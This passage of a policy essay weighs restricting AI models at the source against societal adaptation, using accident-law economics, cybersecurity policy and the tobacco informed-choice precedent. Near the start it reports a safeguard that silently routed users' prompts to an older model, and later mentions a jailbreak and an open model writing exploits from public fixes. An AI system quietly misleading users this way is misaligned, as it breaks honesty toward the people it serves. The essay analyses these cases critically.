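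Anthropic faced the problem on a smaller scale in June 2026. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, had a safeguard against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). When a prompt triggered it, the system sent the prompt to an older model without telling the user. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts AI researchers' objections that this hampered open research and misled people. Anthropic then apologised and made the safeguard visible.

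However, a restriction can allow access for some users and not others. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making selective access a general practice, using a risk assessment to decide how open each model should be, and also investing in society's preparedness. Under such a scheme, trusted defenders can still use restricted models for beneficial purposes.

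Tiered access still requires somebody to decide whom to trust. Through its Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and others early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, comments that the extra time this gives defenders only helps if it reaches beyond firms that could already afford to protect themselves. A small hospital has as good a claim to the tool as Amazon but is much less likely to get it. Tiered access therefore reduces the burden of restrictions, but much of the remaining burden falls on the defenders with the fewest resources.

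### Learning by using

Developers defend iterative deployment by arguing that nobody can learn to live with a technology in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor offer better evidence for this than the companies usually do. Epic, a medical software firm, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so it was in effect using their suspicions to make its predictions. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently had not expected users to have.

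But people can learn from using a technology without exposing everybody to it at once. According to the same authors, the self-driving car company Waymo deployed conservatively and had the best safety record, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Companies faced the threat of regulators revoking their licences throughout. The industry learned from driving on real roads over two decades, under supervision.

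People also learn very little from using a technology when nobody can trace a harm to its cause. After a car crash, investigators can usually say what failed. Social media has had billions of users, yet research on its harms remains inconclusive and contested, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. By the time the evidence is available, habits and businesses have formed around the product. Simons and colleagues quote the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that "the greatest latitude of choice" exists when people first introduce a technology.

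Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that they favour regulating consequential uses as they appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new rules for halting trading. Regulating after a failure works when society can survive the mistake and correct it, but it is not an acceptable way to learn about engineered pandemics. The premise is strongest for frequent, visible and reversible failures, and does not justify releasing a system whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

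### Concentration of power

Keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates its own dangers. If thousands of products rely on one model, they share its flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the early 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could infect huge numbers of them. If a model's weights leak, a society that relied on secrecy has no other defenses prepared. Only employees of the few companies allowed to build such models would have the access needed to study them properly.

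In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use three features to distinguish worrying restrictions from ordinary ones: acting on anticipated harm, limiting people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, they argue, the more extraordinary it is and the stronger the justification it needs.

The US government provided a test case in June 2026, when the White House put Fable and Mythos under export controls covering all foreign nationals after Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) in Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely because the rule was too complicated to comply with. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The restrictions had all three features: they were a control at the source, a handful of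 people decided on them, and the same people lifted them within weeks.

A statute requiring voice-cloning companies to check consent would have only one of the three features, because it would restrict toolmakers for what their customers do. The harm has already happened, to Deborah Del Mastro among others, and a legislature would pass the rule in the usual way. The rule would not concentrate much power in anyone's hands. The premise is an argument against licensing who may build or publish models, and it is much weaker against ordinary product rules.

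In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan fairly ask anyone who proposes exceptional powers to say where those powers would stop, whether at open-weight models, at every new release or at the movement of researchers between countries. Otherwise, they expect demands for control to grow with each advance. They are less worried about modest measures, and think evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

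### Building defences in time

Toner's proposal centres on the adaptation buffer, the period when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She sees two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay when a capability becomes widely available, and she considers it valuable that companies keep their newest models private for a while. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, for instance by running trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

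Simple arithmetic makes the idea testable. Suppose that, after a capability first appears in a frontier model (one of the most capable of the day), open-weight models take L months to match it and a defence takes D months to build. Society is then exposed for D − L months if D is greater than L, and otherwise not at all.

Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, provides a realistic value for D. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. At the old pace, the April fixes would have taken about 14 months. Barry's low estimate of L for cyber capabilities is six months.

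But a fix protects nobody until people install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect users who are slow to update. If "several" means four, D rises from one month to five. That is a month shorter than the cyber lag, but longer than the roughly three months Raschka found open models take to catch up in general ability.

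| Case | D (months) | L (months) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox fixes at the old pace | 14 | 6 | 8 months |
| Fixes with early access to AI | 1 | 6 | None, with 5 months to spare |
| The same, plus 4 months for slow updaters | 5 | 6 | None, with 1 month to spare |
| The same, with the shorter general lag | 5 | 3 | 2 months |
| The same, with open weights held back 2 more months | 5 | 5 | None |

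Each month of delay in releasing open weights adds a month to L, as long as nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. A two-month delay would close the two-month gap in the table, and a two-week delay like Z.ai's would shorten it to about six weeks. Delaying the public release of a closed model helps mainly if defenders can use the model before the public can, because they then get a head start on D. In both cases, a month of delay removes at most a month of exposure, and it removes none if nobody spends the month building the defence.

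Mozilla makes the most confident case for this premise, writing in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix). The table partly supports this for Firefox, but Mozilla is an unusually capable defender, with its own security team, control of its own code and early access to the model.

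The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model during the lag. If they could easily get past its safeguards, L would be zero and slow-updating Firefox users would be exposed for the full five months. Anyone arguing for adaptation therefore can't treat safeguards as worthless and still count on having time to prepare, because the safeguards on closed models provide much of that time.

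D also varies widely between defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders because a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend against an attack by OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-assessment group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If a hospital needed 18 months to replace an old system, it would be exposed for a year given the cyber lag, no matter how quickly Mozilla had finished.

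Publishing a fix for a flaw can start a new period of exposure. An attacker has to discover a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* warns against confusing these two skills. A published fix reveals the weakness, so the attacker only has to write the exploit. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3 is already open, users are not protected by a lag before open models gain this ability, and their safety depends on how quickly they receive the update.

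Adaptation is harder still in biology. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. If open-weight models followed at any of the measured lags, that buffer had run out by early 2026. A government could have stockpiled masks in that time, but it could hardly have developed the broad-spectrum antivirals that Toner also mentions. Attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want to screen purchases instead of restricting models.

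Kapoor and Narayanan see the short lag as a reason not to rely on delay. If restrictions can gain only a few months, they write, the urgent priority is to invest in resilience. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this can justify stopping companies from selling a product. They reply that software tools have found flaws at superhuman scale for years. These tools were free to everyone, and they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that 15-year-olds at one point took down leading shopping sites.

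Whether a few months matter depends on D. They would make little difference to the hospital with 18 months of work ahead of it, but they could determine whether Firefox users have the fix before attackers have the model. So the lag is not worth giving up just because it is short, though defenders have reason to hurry.

Society may also fail to build the defences it could build in time. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they do not think the US federal government is good at any of these. Simons and colleagues, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, add that the benefits of resilience spread so widely that no single party has much incentive to pay for it. Toner would not like society's chances if several new threats arrived at once, within a few years.

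### Fire and electricity

Defenders of adaptation often appeal to history, and Zaremba's essay for the OpenAI Foundation makes the most detailed version of this argument. He writes that societies learned to live with fire through fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Electricity brought fires and electrocutions after Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in Manhattan in 1882. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, the National Electrical Code and independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories made electricity safe enough for a child to flip a switch.

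Most of these eight measures govern how products are made or installed before the public uses them. Wire makers insulate the wire, manufacturers and electricians supply the breakers, and the electrical code sets the rules for wiring a building. Underwriters Laboratories tests products, and manufacturers must get its approval where a law, an insurer or a large buyer requires it. Builders and their suppliers are responsible for using fire-resistant materials and meeting building codes. Only the hydrants and the fire departments are plainly institutional defences. People did teach their children not to play with matches, but none of the eight measures is public education.

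On this count six of the eight bind a producer and resemble controls at the source. A defender of adaptation could object that the source of electrical danger was the power station, and that nobody made the current harmless. Wires and breakers are downstream of the generator, just as an email filter is downstream of a language model. Similarly, a building code changes houses but not fire. If only the generator or the flame counts as the source, none of the eight resembles a control at the source.

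Both counts place the duty on businesses that sell or build something, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. The household that plugged in a lamp did not have to inspect the insulation. The analogy therefore supports safety rules for companies that make AI products, including those that build on someone else's model, at least as well as it supports adaptation, and it does not support relying on an informed public.

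The comparison with earlier technologies fits less well on timing. Zaremba writes that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe," but concedes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, while AI allows only years. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety to be the manufacturers' responsibility. People were hurt before earlier technologies became safe, and society may not have decades to adapt to AI.

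### Adding or replacing

Most of the argument supports adding adaptation to controls at the source. Those controls shouldn't be relied on alone, because capabilities spread, people get round safeguards and restrictions have drawbacks. But removing them would shorten the buffer of time for adapting, which is a reason to keep them. Toner explicitly combines the two approaches. She wants governments to put most of their effort into defences and use limited delays to give those defences time.

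Narayanan and Kapoor come closer than Toner to replacement. With limited exceptions, they oppose measures that restrict who can get powerful AI, such as removing dangerous knowledge from models and limiting how other developers can modify them. They would still require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent and to report when something goes wrong, but these requirements don't change what a model can do. Their strongest reason for going further is that restrictions draw attention away from sturdier defences. Yet they mostly blame governments' neglect of resilience on slow and fragmented policymaking, which lifting restrictions on AI would not fix.

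Replacing developers' restrictions with adaptation makes sense once a capability is freely available in open-weight models, because restricting it on one company's servers then achieves little. But this applies only to capabilities that are already widely available. Each new one begins with a few developers, who can still decide how it spreads.

The argument is also limited to misuse by people. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would protect against AI systems acting on their own, but Toner explicitly excludes loss of control. She writes that humanity has long experience with people misusing new tools but no experience with machines more capable than itself.

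Simons and colleagues report the objection that talk of resilience presents the technology as inevitable and passes responsibility downstream. The objection about inevitability is partly right. The technology's spread within a year or two may well be unavoidable, but the exact date isn't fixed, and a developer who publishes weights because they expect others to do so anyway helps make the prediction come true. The charge of fatalism would be unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the idea that technology determines its own future. It better fits a company that calls the spread of its own product a fact others must adjust to.

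The objection is right that the argument leaves a gap about responsibility. Even if all six premises are true and the best place to stop phishing is the email filter, it does not follow that the email provider should pay for the filter, or that the customer should bear the loss when it fails. The premises concern where a defence works, so the argument needs another premise about who is responsible for providing it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that resilience usually means exercising control "at the lowest possible level", and the lowest level on their list is the end user. Their own proposals place less of the burden on users than this principle suggests. Against phishing they recommend email filters, browser protections and secure operating systems, and list security training for users last. A developer who took only the principle from them could hand the whole job to the user.

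## Who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost

Economists who study accidents ask which party could prevent a harm at the lowest cost, then look for a law that gives that party a reason to prevent it. This rule differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's "lowest possible level".

The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost often has little reason to do so because of externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produced it. A company that sells a voice-cloning tool without a consent check saves the price of the check, while strangers lose money to the scammers among its customers. Those losses never appear in the company's accounts. In practice, potential victims can't strike a deal in advance with every firm whose customers might one day defraud them, even if pooling their money to pay for the check would save them more than it cost, so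 the law has to decide who carries the burden.

### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the best-known answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted accident law to minimise the sum of the harm from accidents, the spending to avoid them, and the cost of running the legal system. On this view, some accidents are not worth preventing because prevention would cost more than the harm. The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest total cost. According to the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider*, Calabresi argued that this party should pay for the prevention in some situations. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls Calabresi's book "unquestionably the most important" of its half-century on tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm.

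The principle applies regardless of who is most to blame. A scammer is far more to blame than a bank, but a rule addressed to scammers prevents little harm if the police cannot find them.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for whether skipping a single precaution is negligent. In January 1944 a tug crew accidentally set a barge adrift, and it sank with a cargo of flour while the man employed to watch it was ashore. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody on board. Under his formula, as given in Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L).

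Suppose a watchman costs $50 a day, and leaving the barge empty creates a 1% chance each day of losing $10,000. The expected loss is $100 a day, so the owner should hire him. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare the precaution's cost (B) with how much it would reduce the expected loss.

Hand applied his test to the owner of the sunken barge, who was a victim, so the formula doesn't automatically favour the public over companies. If a family can agree on a code word in three minutes, B is tiny and the family ought to do it.

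### When both sides can take care

The tug crew could have handled the ropes better, and the owner could have kept a watchman. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* distinguishes bilateral accidents like this one, in which both parties can reduce the risk, from unilateral accidents, in which only the injurer can.

Sometimes one side's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. If phone networks could block every cloned voice, families would not need code words, and only the cheaper measure should go ahead. But a seat belt protects a driver only if the manufacturer fits it and the driver buckles it, so the law has to give both a reason to act. Leaving all losses with victims gives a manufacturer no reason to take care, but making companies refund every loss in full gives customers less reason to question a suspicious payment. Most people would still want to avoid the distress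 of a scam such as a fake kidnapping, even if they got their money back.

A negligence rule avoids this problem. The company pays only if it skipped a precaution that passes Hand's test, so it takes the precaution. The victim bears any remaining losses, so they have a reason to be careful too. A rule that makes the company pay unless the victim was careless has a similar effect. Both rules work only if courts can judge what reasonable care would have been and victims know about the risk.

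Shavell also distinguishes firms that endanger their customers from firms that endanger strangers. Customers who understand a danger can refuse to buy, which gives the firm some reason to be careful even if no one sues. The families who receive cloned-voice calls usually have no dealings with the company that made the tool, so they can't put pressure on it by refusing to buy.

### A worked example

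The figures in this example are invented. Suppose cloned-voice fraud costs the public $500 million a year, and there are three ways to respond. An awareness course takes an hour from each of ten million people, whose time is valued at $20 an hour, and cuts losses by 10 per cent. A consent check in the cloning tool costs $20 million and cuts losses by 30 per cent. Payment holds at banks cost $60 million and cut losses by 40 per cent.

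| Measure, taken alone | Cost | Loss prevented | Net result | Cost plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 million |
| Awareness course | $200 million | $50 million | −$150 million | $650 million |
| Consent check | $20 million | $150 million | +$130 million | $370 million |
| Payment holds | $60 million | $200 million | +$140 million | $360 million |
| Consent check, with unrestricted tools freely available | $20 million | $10 million | −$10 million | $510 million |

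The banks come out as the least-cost avoider, but only by $10 million, which is well within the error of any real estimate. Each dollar spent on the consent check prevents $7.50 of loss, compared with $3.33 for the holds and 25 cents for the course.

The check and the holds can be combined. If each measure cuts its percentage of the remaining loss, the two cost $80 million and leave $210 million of fraud, for a net gain of $210 million. Adding the course would then cost $200 million and prevent only another $21 million of fraud.

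The course does badly mainly because it takes an hour. If a three-minute conversation about a code word worked equally well, it would cost $10 million and produce a net gain of $40 million. The audience's time is easy to overlook because nobody bills for it. The $2 million that Microsoft and OpenAI put into their Societal Resilience Fund, for example, does not include the hours people spend on the courses.

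Now suppose unrestricted cloning tools are freely available, so scammers can avoid the check and it cuts losses by only 2 per cent. The three measures still rank in the same order by net result, but the check is now worse than doing nothing, because it would have to prevent 4 per cent of losses to pay for itself. The banks become the clear least-cost avoider. Developers describe this situation when they say that others will supply the technology anyway.

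However, somebody had to release the unrestricted tools. Before the release, the best combination of measures was worth $210 million a year. Afterwards, the best option is payment holds alone, worth $140 million. The release therefore costs the public $70 million a year even if the banks respond perfectly, and that loss is also an externality. A court or legislature that looks for the least-cost avoider only after a release will identify the banks, when beforehand it might well have identified the developer who was about to publish.

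### What users know

One objection to placing the burden on developers is that users know their own situation and developers do not. A chatbot's maker cannot know that someone asking about painkillers also takes a blood thinner unless that person mentions it. An accountant who connects an AI agent to the payroll knows which payments are normal. A lawyer can look up a court case before citing it and find out whether the model invented it. The objection holds for harms like these, where the user chose the system, can see the relevant fact and has time to act on it, and a check by the user may well take the least time and money.

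People's knowledge of their own circumstances doesn't protect them when the danger comes from somebody else's use of the system. Del Mastro knew her daughter's voice better than any software company could, and the fraud worked because she recognised it. Such knowledge is also no help against an engineered pathogen or a hidden flaw in a product.

Developers can also see which mistakes many users make, which no single user can. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, makes this point about software. If customers routinely fail to turn on secure settings, it wants the maker to turn them on by default instead of giving customers "stronger advice".

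The two sides may also disagree about how large the risk is. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, models an injurer and a victim with different beliefs about the probability of harm. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whether or not it was careless, and it chooses its precautions based on its own estimate of that probability. Franzoni concludes that if this estimate is lower than the victim's, the best rule is strict liability with damages above the actual loss. A developer that is more confident in its product's safety than the people it might hurt fits this case. If the injurer's estimate is higher than the victim's, Franzoni favours a negligence rule.

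### When the responsible party cannot pay

Liability also works badly against a party that is too poor to pay for the harm it causes, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a start-up has $10 million in assets and a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose no more than its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $1 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though Hand's test would require the safeguard, which costs one-fiftieth of the expected harm.

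If a company couldn't pay for the harm its product might cause, the law can require the safeguard before the product is sold. It can also make the company buy insurance, since an insurer with enough money to pay has a reason to inspect the product and charge more to insure a dangerous one. For the worst harms, such as a pandemic, even the richest AI developer couldn't compensate the victims. The threat of paying afterwards is then a weak incentive, and rules that apply beforehand matter more.

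Proposals against fraud often make banks responsible, partly because banks are easy to find and can pay. Scammers are hard to find, and a volunteer who modifies an open-weight model may have no money. These proposals can put responsibility on a bank even when someone else could have prevented the fraud more cheaply.

### Who benefits from measures that take effort

Total costs and savings don't show who gets the protection. Public-health researchers have studied this problem because a campaign can improve average health while widening the gap between rich and poor. Lorenc and colleagues (2013) compared systematic reviews and found some evidence that media campaigns widened such gaps, whereas higher tobacco prices and giving people resources narrowed them. Workplace smoking bans also seemed to widen gaps, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether a measure uses education or rules.

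Adams and colleagues (2016), writing about diet and obesity, based their explanation on agency, or how much a measure relies on people's own knowledge, time, money and effort. A leaflet about salt relies heavily on these, while putting less salt in bread requires none of them from the people who eat it. *What works to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in hospitalisations and readmissions* makes the same point about self-care programmes, which risk helping marginalised people least.

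When a programme has several steps, small disadvantages at each one multiply. *Does Consideration and Assessment of Effects on Health Equity Affect the Conclusions* describes a "staircase" in which vulnerable groups lose out at each step, from coverage and screening to following the advice, so that a treatment or programme may be up to two thirds less effective for them. Suppose a hypothetical course on avoiding fraud reaches 80 per cent of a well-off group, 80 per cent of those people understand it, and 80 per cent of those who understand it remember it when a fraudster calls. About 51 per cent of the group end up protected. If each figure is 55 per cent in a poorer group, only about 17 per cent of that group are protected.

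The evidence is mixed. *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, which covers 29 reviews and 150 studies, found that food subsidies and immunisation narrowed inequalities, other policies made no difference, and some appeared to widen them. *Caries Preventive Interventions and Oral Health Inequalities* reports that fluoridated water may narrow inequalities in tooth decay, while one programme combining fluoride, education and toothbrushing may widen them. But supervised daily toothbrushing at nursery school also appears to narrow them. Children still have to brush, but the nursery sets aside the time and makes sure they do.

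Fraud may follow a different pattern from tooth decay, partly because criminals have reason to prefer victims with money. Still, an hour's course is easier to fit in for people with regular working hours and good English, and people need a relative to agree a code word with, while a payment hold covers every customer of the bank. Valuing people's time at their wages would make this inequality harder to see, because a cleaner's hour would count for less than a lawyer's. The flat $20 in the example avoids this problem, but a loss of $5,400 is still counted as equally bad for the cleaner and the lawyer.

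### US cybersecurity policy

OpenAI wants its AI resilience ecosystem to resemble cybersecurity. In that field, the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) stated that "end users bear too great a burden" and that one person's careless click should not affect national security. Kemba Walden, then acting national cyber director, said, "we tend to devolve responsibility for cybersecurity downward", according to SecurityWeek.

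The strategy's proposals closely follow the economic argument. Software makers could use their market position to disclaim all liability in their contracts, leaving the public to bear the cost of insecure products. The White House wanted Congress to stop powerful companies from doing this, and to hold makers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. A "safe harbor" would shield companies that followed good development practice, much as a negligence rule does. An open-source developer would not be held responsible for a component that a company had built into a commercial product.

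CISA's Secure by Design programme took a softer approach, asking makers to build security into products before sale. ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge* reports that around 70 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, had signed the programme's pledge by May 2024 and that the total later passed 180. Signatories promised to make a good-faith effort towards the pledge's goals over a year, but CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is voluntary and has no legal force. The government had more leverage as a customer, and required companies selling it software to attest that they followed secure development practices.

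The Trump administration has since dropped most of the compulsory part. It withdrew a plan to write the attestations into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), and in January 2026 the White House budget office cancelled the government-wide requirement to collect them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led Secure by Design, resigned in April 2025, leaving its future in doubt. The programme still had a manager that June, according to Washington Technology's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (2025).

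The budget office called the attestations "unproven and burdensome" and complained that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). In Hand's terms, it argued that B was too high for the risk the attestations removed. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, disagrees about the burden. He heads SAFECode, a software industry body, which did not find the attestation especially burdensome because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices.

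In March 2026, the White House replaced its 2023 approach with *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America*. The strategy tells every American to "take practical steps to protect themselves and their families", while promising that citizens "do not stand alone" and that the government will pursue the attackers. It also promises to streamline regulation and "address liability", without specifying whether software makers would face more or less of it. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the strategy as a departure from the earlier attempt to shift liability towards developers. Some senators want to go further and limit the liability of large technology firms, which the privacy group EPIC opposes in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*.

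In a review published in August 2026, CISA repeated its original argument that software producers should eliminate whole classes of flaw instead of expecting customers to patch faster and faster. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5 per cent of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have ranked among the 25 worst nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames company culture and slow adoption of Secure by Design rather than technical difficulty. The catalogue includes products from companies that never signed the pledge, so the figure cannot show whether signing made a difference. But it suggests that many makers have failed to take well-known precautions while customers bore the losses, as the theory of externalities would predict.

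In November 2026, Lord and Zabierek launched a software safety organisation to advance their work from outside government, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

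## Informed choice and the tobacco precedent

Identifying the least-cost avoider does not depend on whether the injured person agreed to take the risk. Companies that sell dangerous products often argue that this agreement should decide who is responsible. Under the principle of informed choice, people who know about a risk and take it anyway should bear the consequences. The company only has to warn people about the danger, which is fairly cheap, and the user takes on the loss and the legal responsibility.

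The principle of informed choice is persuasive when someone understands the danger, can easily avoid it and puts nobody else at risk. A tourist who reads the avalanche bulletin and then climbs the mountain alone meets these conditions fairly well. Smokers meet them much less well, but the cigarette industry relied on the informed-choice argument for decades.

### How a warning became a defence

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The FTC responded with a rule that would have required cigarette companies to mention death and cancer in their advertisements and on the pack. Congress instead passed a milder law, the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From January 1966, every pack had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The Act barred regulators and states from requiring any other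 health statement on the pack and, for more than three years, any health statement in advertisements. In 1969 Congress strengthened the wording and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971, but it also barred the states from imposing their own health-based rules on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes.

The American cigarette warning label probably had little effect on smoking. In *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model*, Levy, Yuan and Li (2018) class the warnings used since 1966 as minimal. Their simulation assumes that a small text warning cuts smoking by 1 per cent and a large graphic one by 4 per cent.

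The argument that smokers had made an informed choice helped tobacco companies in court. Rose Cipollone of New Jersey started smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the following year. In 1988 a jury found that one of them, Liggett, should have warned her of the dangers before 1966. The jury also decided that she had knowingly taken the risk and was 80 per cent responsible for her illness, so her estate received nothing for Liggett's failure to warn her. Her husband won $400,000 on a separate claim that Liggett had broken promises made in its advertising.

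The case reached the Supreme Court as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, and in 1992 the court ruled on how the labelling laws affected such claims. It held that the 1965 Act left smokers free to sue under state law, but that the 1969 Act barred claims that a company's advertising after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings than Congress required. Smokers could still sue over deliberate lies, broken promises and conspiracy to hide the facts. The 1969 Act had nonetheless relieved tobacco companies of much of their legal responsibility for the harm from smoking, while doing little to prevent that harm.

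A company can use informed choice as a defense only against people who made the choice. In the 1990s, state governments sued the tobacco companies to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The states had not chosen to smoke, so the defense did not apply to them. In 1998, the companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years.

### "Freedom of choice"

*Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) reports that tobacco companies seldom used the phrase "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". In public relations that phrase meant liberty, but in court it meant that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries.

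The second meaning, that adults should be free to smoke, is much easier to accept than the first, that smokers are to blame for their illnesses. Someone can support that freedom and still believe a tobacco company owes something to the customers it makes ill. Similarly, most countries let people drive but still argue about who should pay for a crash. By using the same words for both meanings, the industry could win agreement about liberty and then rely on it to argue that smokers were to blame.

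Smokers' choice was also less informed than the companies claimed. The industry told juries that smokers had known the risk, while casting doubt on that risk in public. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a review of lessons from tobacco, notes that internal documents showed the industry knew its products were addictive and caused cancer. Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

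Other industries have made similar arguments. *Corporate practices and health* describes how car makers long resisted regulation, including rules on seat belts and airbags, by blaming the driver. Tobacco companies have continued to use such language. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm*, a study of two large companies' press releases and annual reports from 2011 to 2021, quotes Philip Morris International promising smokers the information to make "an informed choice" among its newer products. According to the study, this covertly blames any customer who fails to pick the better product.

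### Education from the tobacco companies

In September 1984 the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's lobbying body, also launched an educational program, the "Responsible Living Program", with a booklet for parents and teenagers called *Helping Youth Decide*. The booklet gave advice on discussing "adult decisions" but, as Multinational Monitor points out, contained nothing specifically about smoking.

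Court cases in the 1990s made tobacco companies' internal papers public, and Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz analysed nearly 500 of those about youth programmes. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) summarises their findings. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes as a legislative tool. In 1991 Philip Morris wrote that it would judge its youth initiatives by whether they led to fewer laws "restricting or banning our sales and marketing activities" and more laws favourable to the industry. The researchers found no sign that any company had checked whether the programmes stopped young people from smoking, and they found no programme that discussed addiction.

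Landman worked for the American Lung Association, which campaigns against smoking, and 500 documents can't show what every employee hoped to achieve. But Philip Morris chose its own test of success, and a company that wants to know whether a course works will normally measure its effect on the people who take it. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, cite earlier research on two other uses of such programmes. The programmes gave the companies something to point to in court and drew money away from campaigns that confronted the industry.

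A programme with a cynical purpose might still do some good. From 1998 to 2002, Philip Morris ran television advertisements under the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke", in which confident teenagers explained why they had decided not to smoke. From February 2000, the advertisements competed with "truth", a campaign by the non-profit American Legacy Foundation that attacked tobacco companies directly. In its best-known advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters, one for each American whom smoking killed that day.

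Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to the truth*, compared the "truth" campaign with Philip Morris's anti-smoking advertisements, using telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds before "truth" began and ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not, and they were more open to the idea of smoking. Lack of exposure can't explain the difference, because 75 per cent of the 6,233 teenagers in the second survey recalled a "truth" advertisement and 66 per cent recalled one from Philip Morris, according to a companion report, *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002).

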